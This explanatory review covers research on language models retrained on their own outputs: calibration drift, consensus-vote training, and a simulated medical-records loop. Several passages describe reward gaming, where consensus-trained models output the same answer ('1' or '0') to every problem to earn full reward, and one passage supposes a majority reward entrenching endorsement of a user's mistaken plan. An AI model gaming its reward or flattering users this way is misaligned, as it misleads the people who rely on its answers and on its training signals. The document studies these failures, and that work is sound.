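The experiment shows that after this kind of retraining, a model can answer wrongly with a token probability above 0.9 on questions it used to get right. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that average confidence stays level while accuracy falls.

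### Qwen retrained on its own quiz answers

Sumit and colleagues drew the 3,000 questions for their loop from two public sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Qwen3-1.7B answered each question once, in at most 32 tokens, at temperature 1 and with top-p set to 95%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for two passes over the answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and merged the added weights into the model before the next round. They ran the standard loop with three random seeds.

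Their test used 600 other questions, the English items of a multilingual version of MMLU. They measured confidence by the probability that the model gave to each option letter. Models tend to favour some letters regardless of the question, so the researchers first subtracted each letter's average score. They also had to store the scores very precisely, because at the start the chosen option had a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions. Rounding would have turned many of these probabilities into ties. Any method that merely made the model less confident would then have broken the ties and appeared to improve how well the model ranked its answers by confidence.

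To calibrate the starting model, the researchers fitted a temperature on half of the questions, checked it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The average temperature was 10.5, a very large correction, and it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.391 to 0.074. Calibration drift is mean confidence minus accuracy after round 5, with that temperature still applied.

| | Start | After five rounds |
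|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy among the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

The first two changes are within noise. Calibration drift was +0.049, with little variation between seeds, so a model that started out calibrated had become overconfident by about five percentage points. This drift would have been hard to see without the initial correction, since raw ECE rose by only 0.015 because mean confidence was already 96.3% and had little room to rise.

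The bottom row matters most to anyone who acts on confident answers, because it covers the most confident fifth, which an operator would be most likely to release unchecked. Of the 120 questions in this group, the model got 104 right at the start and an average of 96 right after five rounds, so errors rose from 16 to 24 even though overall accuracy was stable. AUROC barely reflects this change because it gives the same weight to every pair of right and wrong answers, wherever they fall in the ranking. Average precision, which gives more weight to the surest answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, with a clear drop in all three runs.

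### What made the model surer

In theory, one training pass over exact samples does not push a model towards higher confidence on average, but the standard loop made two passes and truncated its samples. Sumit and colleagues changed the number of passes and the truncation separately, then together, and measured the entropy of the answers the model generated for training. In the standard loop, this entropy fell by 60% in four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117.

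| Loop | Runs | Entropy left after four rounds | Calibration drift after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p 95% | 3 | 40% | +0.049 |
| Top-p switched off | 1 | 54% | +0.026 |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers | 3 | 60% | −0.003 |
| One pass over all the answers | 3 | 79% | −0.017 |
| One pass, top-p switched off | 1 | 101% | −0.073 |

Dropping the second pass reduced the sharpening more than switching off top-p did, and doing both stopped it. The researchers conclude that the repeated pass caused most of the sharpening and top-p truncation caused the rest.

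That conclusion needs some qualification, because a second pass also doubles the amount of training. The run on half the answers separates the two effects, since it saw each answer twice but had as many training steps as a single pass over all the answers. Two passes over all the answers left 40% of the entropy, two passes over half of them left 60%, and one pass over all of them left 79%. So the amount of training seems to matter at least as much as the repetition. An operator can address both by dropping the second pass, which takes no extra work.

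Top-p truncation also became more restrictive as the model's output distribution sharpened. It left only one token to choose from at 73% of the steps at the start and at 90% by the end.

In the last row, the entropy of the model's own answers stayed flat, yet its confidence on the exam questions fell well below its accuracy. Sumit and colleagues suggest that fitting tokens to which the model already gave a high probability raises its confidence, while fitting low-probability tokens lowers it. This explanation fits all their results, but they came up with it after seeing them, and the last row comes from a single run.

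*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) provides independent evidence on truncation by comparing loops with a top-p of 80% to loops with no truncation in ten settings, covering five languages and several small models. Over nine rounds, perplexity on held-out human text rose by a factor of 2.5 to 48 with truncation, and by a factor of at most 4.7 without it. In the main English experiment, the truncated models became more confident in their predictions on human text while giving lower probability to the words people had actually written. This is close to silent degradation at the level of single tokens, although the experiment did not test whether the models could answer questions.

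Exact sampling did not fully protect those models. In Srivastava's largest set of English runs, perplexity on human text still rose 3.8-fold at temperature 1 with no truncation. When the temperature was raised to 1.25 to counteract the sharpening, perplexity rose 45-fold.

### What the remedies did to confidence

Some proposed remedies for model collapse change the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, argue that models are overconfident in their own text and that retraining amplifies this. Their truncated cross-entropy therefore ignores every token that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold $c$:

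$$\text{loss}(p)=\begin{cases}-\ln p & \text{if } p\le c\\ 0 & \text{if } p>c\end{cases}$$

With $c=0.9$, a token at 50% contributes 0.69, as in ordinary training, and a token at 95% contributes nothing. They also tried focal loss, an older method that reduces the weight of confident tokens gradually:

$$\text{loss}(p)=-(1-p)^k\ln p$$

With $k=2$, a token at 50% keeps a quarter of its usual weight, and a token at 95% keeps a quarter of one percent.

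The researchers tested both losses on two models of about a billion parameters. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. A model passed a test item if it gave a true statement about its training text a higher probability than a false one, and it failed overall if it scored below 75% on the oldest part of the data. The researchers report in the abstract that truncated cross-entropy let a model tolerate 2.3 times as much generated data before failing, but in the conclusion they put the gain in operating life at 1.7 times. Both figures are for Wikipedia text. On the second dataset, which adds common-sense and maths problems, Llama 3.2 1B scored 73.4% after the first rewritten stage with truncated cross-entropy and 74.6% with the ordinary loss, so both versions had already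 failed.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues never measured calibration, although they designed the loss around confidence. Sumit and colleagues did so by swapping the new losses and several other remedies into their own loop:

| Change to the standard loop | Calibration drift | AUROC | Accuracy of the surest fifth | Change in raw ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 | +0.015 |
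| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 | +0.005 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 | +0.014 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 | −0.034 |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 | −0.010 |
| Half the answers replaced with reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 | −0.072 |

*Averages of three runs after five rounds. The starting model had an AUROC of 0.711 and was right on 0.867 of its surest fifth.*

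None of these changes affected accuracy by more than about a percentage point. Truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its probabilities, kept confidence close to accuracy but did not clearly improve the ranking of answers. Focal loss and training on two different answers to each question both improved the ranking but left the model underconfident, which is easier to correct than a poor ranking. After a further temperature adjustment, ECE under focal loss fell from 0.147 to 0.094, and AUROC stayed well above that of standard training.

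These differences are small, and the researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. They also could not separate the benefit of focal loss from the benefit of training less. Training on half the answers gave an AUROC of 0.721, and with three runs each, the gap between that and 0.742 could be due to chance.

Mixing in reference answers, the correct answers supplied with the question sets, gave the most surprising result, because keeping human data in the mix is the standard defence against collapse. The model did not become more accurate on the exam, and at its original temperature its mean confidence fell to about 38%, although 57% of its answers were right. Users would therefore have distrusted many correct answers. The reference answers may well have protected the model against collapse, though the standard loop had not caused collapse after five rounds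 either. An operator who adds them would still need to recalibrate the model.

Keeping only the more confident half of each round's answers had the opposite effect. Calibration drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. Sumit and colleagues cite a proof that filtering by confidence can prevent collapse, but the proof assumes that a fixed base model does the scoring. In their loop, the retrained model scored its own answers and then trained on the ones it was most confident in. They ran this test once and call it a warning, not a result. The warning is still useful because confidence is the obvious filter for a team without labels.

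### Why raw ECE flatters a softer model

Reference answers were the best remedy in the table by raw ECE but the worst by drift from a calibrated start, with both measures taken on the same trained models.

Almost all of the starting model's raw ECE came from overconfidence. Mixing in reference answers lowered its uncorrected mean confidence from 96.3% to roughly 89%, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy and improved raw ECE. But the correction temperature of 10.5 suited a model with much sharper output probabilities, so applying it pushed confidence far too low.

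Raw ECE is useful to an operator who shows users the uncorrected probabilities, since these are less exaggerated after the softening. But it can't distinguish a model whose confidence has become a better guide to its errors from one that is slightly less confident about everything, and a small rise in temperature produces the second kind of model without any training. Drift measures how far an existing confidence correction has gone out of date, which is what anyone already using one needs to know.

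Sumit and colleagues overstate when they write that every remedy they tested would look like an improvement by raw expected calibration error (ECE). In their own figures, raw ECE rose slightly from the start with truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus, though by less than in the standard loop. With the confidence filter it rose by 0.020, more than in the standard loop. The remedies that look better by raw ECE are those that soften the model's predictions a lot.

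### Why the two loops came out differently

| | Keisha and colleagues | Sumit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Generated text | Continuations of Wikipedia passages | Short answers to quiz questions |
| Human text in the training set | 75%, 50% or none | None in the standard loop |
| Training per round | Half a pass | Two passes, with LoRA |
| Rounds | Up to 15 | 5 |
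| Confidence measure | Greedy rate; token probability of single answers | Probability of option letters, calibrated at the start |
| Accuracy | Fell | Almost unchanged |
| Confidence | High on some wrong answers, low on others | Rose |

The training text is the most likely reason for the difference in accuracy. A model that trains on short answers practises answering questions in every round, even when the answers are wrong, while one that trains on Wikipedia continuations practises continuing text. Any errors in a long continuation also build on each other.

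Liu and Han (2026) came close to combining the two designs in *Break Step*. They retrained Qwen3-1.7B, the model Sumit and colleagues used, on its own continuations of Wikipedia text, the material Keisha and colleagues used. Within three rounds, its output was turning into lists of words and switching between languages. The text's perplexity, measured with a separate model, GPT-2-large, rose to 2.6 times its starting value. So this kind of loop can degrade Qwen3-1.7B, and the model's accuracy in the quiz experiment probably stayed stable in large part because it was retrained on quiz answers.

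The match isn't exact because Liu and Han started from models without instruction training, updated all the weights, and set the sampler to penalise repeated words. That penalty may itself have made the text less coherent. They ran this Qwen loop once with independent random draws and did not test the models' accuracy on questions.

Differences in the amount of training could also contribute. The Gemma loop trained on 256,000 tokens per round (half a pass over 8,000 pieces of 64 tokens). The quiz-answer loop trained on at most 192,000 (two passes over 3,000 answers of up to 32 tokens), and most quiz answers are much shorter than the limit. The Gemma loop also ran for up to three times as many rounds. Its run with 25% generated text still answered the Cortés question correctly at round 4 but got it wrong at round 6, so an experiment that stopped at round 5 could have missed the change.

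LoRA is a weaker explanation. Although it limits how much of a model can change, the perplexity of LoRA-trained models on human text still rose between 2.5 and 21.8 times under truncation in Srivastava's experiments. Restarting each round from the base model, instead of continuing from the last version, may not make much difference either. Liu and Han tried both with one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, and got matching results after three rounds.

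Their main finding concerns a fault in how researchers sample text. When vLLM, a popular program for running language models, receives one random seed for a whole batch, every prompt in the batch gets the same random draws. If the seed also repeats in every round, the same phrases keep being sampled and training reinforces them. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds, but it stayed above 0.99 when each prompt had its own seed. Keisha and colleagues fixed their random seeds, so the same fault could in principle have sped up their model's collapse. It probably didn't, because the only library they name that would run the language model is Hugging Face Transformers, which normally draws separately for each prompt in a batch.

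The difference in confidence is harder to explain because the two groups measured different things. One used the token probability of a written-out answer and the other used the probability of an option letter, and these can change independently. Only Sumit and colleagues averaged confidence over a whole test. The published figures are consistent with Gemma's average confidence rising, falling or staying level while its accuracy declined.

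### What small models can't settle

Sumit and colleagues repeated part of their work on a model with 8 billion parameters, running the standard loop twice. After five rounds, the temperature fitted at the start gave an ECE of 0.086 in one run and 0.088 in the other, only slightly worse than the 0.084 and 0.070 from a temperature refitted on labels. They did not test the losses or the confidence filter at that size.

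In another 8B run, they trained the model only on reference answers. Its ECE under the original temperature rose to 0.247, a far larger change than training on its own answers had caused. Fine-tuning on correct, human-supplied answers can therefore disturb a model's calibration more than retraining on its own outputs does, so a shift in confidence after an update isn't enough to conclude that the model's own text was responsible.

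Widely used commercial models are much larger than any of these, and the companies that retrain them can filter generated text, add new human data and reward answers that pass a check. Neither group's loop checked whether the generated text was correct. Their figures therefore can't be used to estimate how fast a deployed model would lose accuracy or gain confidence, and two model sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend with scale. Results also vary widely among models of similar size. When Liu and Han put eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters through the same procedure with independent random draws, five drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three rounds.

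## Experiments that train a model on its own majority answer

The loops described so far trained on whatever the model wrote, right or wrong. In consensus training, the model answers each question many times, and training favours the answers that match the most common one. The method needs no labels. It relies on the most common answer usually being more accurate than a single answer, and it often works on mathematics. But agreement among answers is also one of the three measures of a model's confidence, so consensus training directly maximises a signal that an operator might be monitoring.

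### How the majority becomes the label

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a simple version. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 16 questions.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
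4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.

The updated model then produces the answers for the next vote, so each step is a very short round of own-output retraining.

Suppose that 20 of the 32 responses to a question end in "12". The training method scores each response by subtracting the average reward of the other 31 from its own reward. A response ending in "12" scores 1 − 19/31, or about 0.39, and any other response scores 0 − 20/31, or about −0.65. These scores set the direction and strength of the update, and they would be the same even if the right answer were 15. If all 32 responses agree, every score is zero and the question has no further effect on the model.

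Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the long-run result as a proposition. Let $y^*$ be the answer to question $x$ that the model starts out most likely to give. Under a majority reward,

$$\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\to 1$$

as training proceeds, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the answer. This holds whether or not $y^*$ is right. Their summary of the objective treats the vote as if it always picked $y^*$, but a real vote is a sample. If a model splits 60/40 between two answers, the less likely one wins about 13% of votes among 32 responses, so a close question could still end on the second choice.

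### Why the accuracy of single answers rises

Take many two-option questions on which a model puts 60% on one option and 40% on the other, and suppose that consensus training pushes the first option to 100% every time. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model's top answer was right to begin with:

| Questions where the top answer is right | Accuracy of one sampled answer, before | After | Agreement after |
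|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 48% | 40% | 100% |

The first row is the calibrated model from the earlier example of random drift. Drift lowered the accuracy of its top answers to 52%, whereas consensus training keeps it at 60% and raises the accuracy of single sampled answers to 60% as well. Consensus training does not change the top answers in any row and only stops the model from giving its second choice. Shafayat and colleagues say that improvement requires a positive "generation-verification gap", which here means that the vote must be right more often than a single answer.

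Results in Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that this accounts for much of the gain in practice. They trained Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, using TTRL. Zuo and colleagues developed TTRL as a form of consensus training in which the model trains on the test questions themselves without seeing the correct answers. The tests were AIME 2024 and AMC, two sets of US school competition problems, and MATH-500, which is easier.

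| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 7.7 | 28.6 | 32.7 |
| Original model, vote among 16 answers | 19.2 | 49.4 | 65.0 |
| After consensus training, one answer | 15.8 | 48.9 | 73.0 |

On AIME and AMC, the trained model was no more accurate in a single attempt than the original model was with a majority vote. On MATH-500 it scored eight points higher than the vote, so training must have added something there. Part of that gain may come from presenting answers better. Another model in the same experiments, Qwen-3-4B, went from 0% to 36.4% on AIME, probably more because it learned to finish solutions in the expected form than because it learned mathematics.

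Zhang and colleagues also tested TTRL, but they generated the test answers at temperature 0, where the model always takes its top token. This removes much of the benefit of suppressing second choices. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.8 to 4.2 points across three models, about as much as when they trained the models on correct answers. The models had already been instruction-tuned, which may also have left less to gain.

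### From early gains to one answer for everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to three sets of problems and, for comparison, trained the same model on the correct answers. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which were in the training sets. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or 919 from older AIME exams, training on majority answers worked as well as training on correct answers. At its peak, training on majority answers roughly doubled the original model's accuracy.

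On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached. It then collapsed as the self-assigned reward jumped. After 1,200 steps the model answered every problem with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the final answer 1. This earned the full reward because every answer matched the majority. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on MATH when training went beyond two passes over the data.

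Zhang and colleagues use their proposition to explain such collapses, but it predicts a milder effect. A model that only became more confident in its original top answer to each question would stay as accurate as its original majority votes. The collapsed model stopped giving those answers, including the correct ones. The reward allows both outcomes because it is highest whenever all the responses to a question match. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when problems are hard, learning to give the same answer to all of them is easier than learning to solve them.

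Measures of confidence conflict for the collapsed model. Its final answers almost all agree, but the tokens before them are close to random, so the average token probability of a whole response would be low. Anyone who read a response would also see that something was wrong.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding responses that matched the model's own majority answer. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, every response to the two questions printed in the paper, one about a sucrose solution and one about a moment of inertia, ended in the answer 0 and earned the full reward. The working was coherent and contained the right answers, but the model replaced them with 0 on the last line. The model could still solve these problems, but a test of its final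 answers would give it the same score as a model that had lost the knowledge.

### Wrong majorities on hard questions

Liao and colleagues found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. The majority among 16 answers from the original 1.5B model was wrong on 35% of MATH-500 questions, 51% of AMC questions and 81% of AIME questions.

Training nevertheless doubled the accuracy of single answers on AIME. One reason is that a wrong label does limited harm when the votes are scattered. If 6 of 32 responses share a wrong answer and the other 26 are wrong in other ways, those 26 correctly get no reward. The harm is greater when one wrong answer already dominates, because each training step then penalises the minority of responses that are right.

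Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *From the Inside Out* that TTRL's developers regard some of these cases as useful negative feedback, but Yang's team blames the majority reward for making models settle too early. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 twice, once with majority labels and once with the correct answers. Agreement rose much faster with majority labels. Accuracy levelled off around step 125, after agreement had reached its ceiling.

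The model trained on majority labels improved from 7.5% to 22.1% accuracy, and the one trained on correct answers reached 62.7%. The 62.7% is a poor measure of mathematical ability because that model had trained on the answers to its own test. The majority-label model did not silently degrade, since its accuracy nearly tripled, but by the end it agreed with itself as much as it ever would while more than three quarters of its answers were wrong.

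Confidence scores can rise as well as agreement. In a separate run with Qwen3-8B on AMC, Yang and colleagues tracked a confidence score based on token probabilities near the end of each response. The score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off.

Accuracy can also fall without a collapse. Liao and colleagues tried consensus training on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. A 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%.

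### Chart questions: less accurate in all five runs

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) report the clearest case of accuracy falling while agreement rises. They wrote a program that draws the same data as a chart in eight styles, varying features such as the plotting software, colours and fonts. The program can calculate the right answer to a question about the data exactly, and that answer is the same for all eight charts, so any difference between a model's answers must come from the model.

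The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images as well as text. They labeled each question with the model's most common answer across the eight drawings, then fine-tuned the model on 250 labeled examples of bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line and scatter charts. This was ordinary fine-tuning on one fixed set of labels, without reinforcement learning. The held-out test consisted of 100 pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes.

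| Run | Trained chart types, one drawing | Trained chart types, vote of eight | Held-out types, one drawing | Held-out types, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, first seed | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
| Dataset 1, second seed | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
| Dataset 1, third seed | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Dataset 2 | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
| Dataset 3 | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

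*Change in accuracy after fine-tuning, in percentage points.*

In every run, accuracy on the held-out charts fell while agreement among the answers rose. For anyone monitoring only agreement, this is silent degradation in the strict sense. On these charts, the majority vote lost 2 to 11 points more accuracy than single answers did. That makes sense because a vote can only correct mistakes that vary from one sampled answer to the next, and training had made the answers more alike.

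The result for scatter charts depended heavily on the data. The model's accuracy on these charts was between 20% and 32% before training, so most of its labels were wrong. With training, accuracy stayed roughly level in the three runs on the first dataset and fell to between 0% and 6% in the other two runs.

Khanbayov and Kurban argue that training for agreement destroys its value as a guide to accuracy, but one result fits this explanation poorly. The AUROC of agreement fell in all five runs on the trained chart types, by 0.014 to 0.124, but rose in all five on the held-out types, by 0.009 to 0.100. AUROC measures how well agreement ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so the rise means that agreement became a better guide to which held-out answers were wrong, even though more of those answers were wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban read the rise as the model growing more confident while answering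 worse, but AUROC does not measure the level of confidence.

The experiment, as described, also has no matching run on correct labels. Three passes over 250 charts of other types might have damaged the model's reading of pie charts whatever the labels were. The runs covered only one model and one fine-tuning setup, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size or cause.

Khanbayov and Kurban contrast their result with work by Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, who also fine-tuned models on consensus labels from altered inputs and reported gains on nine benchmarks. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Kaya and colleagues used natural images and different models, and combined predictions token by token instead of voting on final answers. Khanbayov and Kurban say their study was not a replication. They think the method fails where a model's errors concentrate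 on one wrong answer, which is also where agreement is the weakest evidence that an answer is right.

### When consensus training helps

Whether a majority reward improves a model seems to depend heavily on the model's earlier training. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models specialised in mathematics improved, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its training reward increased. But Liao and colleagues reported that the same model rose from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500, and Zhang and colleagues found a gain of four points.

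Differences in design could explain the conflicting results. Liao and colleagues trained on the test questions, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,024 other problems and set out to study prolonged training. But Zhang and colleagues also trained on other problems and still saw a gain, so exposure to the test questions can't be the whole explanation. How long training ran may matter as much.

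Rahman and colleagues also used a majority reward to improve the accuracy of a Llama model that had not had instruction training. They first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on solutions to 43,500 problems with the full reasoning written out. The method failed when the solutions left out the reasoning.

Training on easier questions also helps prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO questions on which the model's votes agreed most, which requires no labels. The model trained on this subset for three passes without collapsing and performed about as well as one trained on correct answers to the full set. Its reward soon reached about 0.9, so it had little more to gain by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training might still cause a collapse.

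Another remedy is to generate the labels once, before training. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the majority answers from the original model and never updated them, training was much more stable and about as effective. With fixed labels, a model that answers 1 to every problem is rewarded only on problems whose stored label is 1. However, this method doesn't correct labels that were wrong at the start.

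Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and checking it against real labels for 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, was enough to find a stopping point close to the best. The self-assigned reward can't replace this check because it keeps rising after accuracy has peaked.

Liao and colleagues added outside evidence to the vote during training. A second model turned each solution into a short program, and answers that matched the program's output counted for extra votes. With Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME rose to 20.8%, compared with 15.8% under plain voting. On the logic puzzles, where a formal solver did the checking, accuracy reached 78.5% instead of falling to 48.6%. The mathematics check was right only about 73% of the time, so even an unreliable check can help if it uses evidence other than the model's own votes.

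### Confidence rewards and repeated revision

Rahman and colleagues also rewarded confidence directly, without a majority vote. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Accuracy collapsed in every setting. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had remained stable on mathematics with a majority reward, collapsed after about 200 steps.

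Huang and colleagues found that overconfidence can grow even without retraining, when a model is prompted to revise its answers. They compared recalibrating the model before the revisions, after them and at every round. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about which worked best, so an operator can't take a recommendation from it.

### Habits as well as facts

A majority reward can apply to behavior as well as to factual answers. Suppose a user proposes a mistaken plan, and the model endorses it in 20 of 32 responses and objects in the other 12. If a program sorts the responses by whether they endorse the plan, endorsement becomes the label and objections receive no reward. Consensus training should therefore entrench an unwanted habit in the same way as a wrong answer, as long as the habit is already the most common response. This is an inference from how the reward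 works. The consensus experiments above scored short answers to mathematics, science, logic and chart questions and did not test for such changes in behavior.

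## A simulated medical-records loop

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He and colleagues simulated a health system whose AI-written records become the training data for its next AI. They report that the models lost rare findings and missed serious disease while appearing confident. The evidence for the losses is strong, although some figures are inconsistent. It is much weaker for the claim about confidence, because neither of the things they call confidence is a probability of being right.

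### The set-up

In every experiment, the researchers trained a base model on real data (round 0) and used it to generate a synthetic dataset. In round 1, they started again from the original base model and trained it only on that dataset. They repeated this for four synthetic rounds.

| Task | Model | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 216,307 reports |
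| Notes from several specialties | GPT-2 | 790 notes |
| Glaucoma records | Qwen3-8B, trained with LoRA | 1,000 records |
| Discharge instructions | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | 9,464 training examples |
| Reports on chest X-rays | R2GenGPT | 9,781 images with reports |
| Chest X-ray images | A diffusion model, which generates pictures | 5,534 images |

Restarting each round from the base model isolates the effect of the data, since no damaged weights carry over. It also makes round 0 a proper control, with the same base model and the same training, but on human text. The Gemma experiment by Keisha and colleagues lacked such a control. Replacing all the real data, however, is the harshest form of the loop.

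### What disappeared from the notes

The clearest results come from the 790 mixed notes:

| Round | Perplexity on real notes | Distinct words | Distinct medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 18,970 | 656 |
| 1 | 80.7 | 18,258 | 464 |
| 2 | 213.6 | 10,988 | 379 |
| 3 | 440.5 | 7,494 | 303 |
| 4 | 786.6 | 5,850 | 222 |

*The word counts in the first row describe the real notes.*

Over the four rounds, perplexity on real notes rose 45-fold. In the first round alone, perplexity more than quadrupled and the number of medical terms fell by 29%. Total vocabulary fell by only 4% in that round, so a count of distinct words would have shown little of the decline.

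The size of the effect varied with the task. When GPT-2 medium wrote discharge instructions from a patient's diagnoses and medications, its perplexity on real text rose about eightfold, compared with 45-fold on another task. The instructions still became much less useful. Actionable content, such as when to take a medicine or return to hospital, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words, and the models' output increasingly failed to reflect the patient information they were given.

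By round 4, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample of radiology reports that He and colleagues examined. Pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) still did.

Random drift is unlikely to have caused that loss in such a large dataset. Under a bound that Suresh and colleagues derived for simple models, a word that appears just 20 times in the original reports has a more than 99% chance of surviving four rounds. Sharpened sampling is a more likely cause. In a smaller experiment on the same kind of report, the models generated text at temperature 0.7 with unlikely tokens excluded, and each new model made ten training passes over that text, both of which favour common content.

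### When vocabulary rises

In the glaucoma records, by contrast, vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words over four rounds. The ratio of distinct words to total words and the diversity of short phrases also rose. But the new words were mostly irrelevant to the patient, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

The sampler may have contributed, because it penalised repeated words. Such a penalty pushes a model towards words it hasn't used yet, whether or not they belong, and the next model then learns from them. He and colleagues did not test this explanation. The damage came with a falling word count in one specialty and a rising one in another, so neither trend is a reliable sign of a healthy model.

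### The false reassurance rate

The most alarming clinical figure comes from the model that wrote reports on X-ray images. In *R2GenGPT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) connected an image encoder to Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The version that He and colleagues used keeps Llama-2 frozen and trains about 5 million parameters on the image side. Retraining therefore changed only what Llama-2 received from the image, so this experiment tests retraining on a model's own outputs less directly than the others do.

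Every round used the same real X-rays, paired with reports from the round before. At the start, 96.2% of the model's reports were unique. That share fell to 0.9% by round 4, or about 88 different reports for 9,781 images.

A report counts as false reassurance if it states "no acute findings" when the X-ray shows a critical condition. The rate of false reassurance rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The methods section gives no formula or denominator, so the rate could be a share of all reports or only of reports on X-rays that show a critical condition. If 420 of 1,000 X-rays showed a critical condition and 400 of those 420 reports stated "no acute findings", the rate would be 40% of all reports but 95% of the reports on critical cases.

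Other figures from the experiment make the second denominator unlikely. By round 4, the model called 95.2% of the X-rays normal, leaving only 48 abnormal reports per 1,000. If 40.3% were the share of critical cases that received reassurance, the other 59.7% would have to be among those 48 reports. Critical conditions could then appear in at most about 8% of the X-rays, which is hard to believe for images from critical care.

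The first denominator works only if between about 40% and 45% of the X-rays showed a critical condition. In a different sample from the same database, an image classifier found cardiomegaly alone in 64.8%. So the researchers may have used one rule to count reports as normal and a stricter one to count them as reassuring. The tripling is more reliable than the 40% figure because the images stayed the same from round to round, so the increase is threefold with either denominator.

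### Did the model miss disease or did the keyword search?

He and colleagues also measured critical finding sensitivity, the average detection rate for five conditions: pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), effusion, consolidation, fluid in the lung tissue and cardiomegaly. This rate fell from 80% to 8%. The correct answers came from CheXpert, a set of labels for chest X-ray findings. The researchers determined what the model had reported by searching its text for keywords and checking for a negation in the 30 characters before each one.

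That window is too short for some ordinary sentences. In "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", 43 characters separate "No" from "pneumothorax", so the search would record a collapsed lung in a report that rules one out. This could explain why some of the paper's results seem to conflict. Detection of pneumothorax fell from 82% to 30% by one measure, but by another the share of all X-rays reported as showing it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. The same model called 95.2% of X-rays normal. A normal report that mentions pneumothorax only to exclude it would count as both normal and showing pneumothorax if the pneumothorax count handled negation badly or not at all.

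A faulty search could also have inflated the starting sensitivity. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026) lists several report generators tested on the same database, most of which detect about 27% to 33% of findings. The comparison is rough because the usual benchmark covers 14 categories instead of five and labels the generated reports differently, but 80% still looks high. If the model was scored on the images it had trained on, as the description suggests, memorised reports would have raised the figure further.

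Even so, a system that produces 88 reports for nearly 10,000 patients can't be describing what is in their X-rays. But the fall from 80% to 8% probably overstates how much skill the models had to lose, and they already tended to call X-rays normal before the loop began. Wang, Liu and colleagues note that normal cases dominate the training data in this field and bias models towards them.

### What the physicians did

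Two physicians reviewed 100 discharge summaries, four for each of 25 patients, without knowing which round had produced them. They edited each summary until it was clinically acceptable, and the researchers measured how much the text had changed.

| Model | Text changed | AI text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| After one synthetic round | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| After two and three synthetic rounds | 87.6% on average | below 22% |

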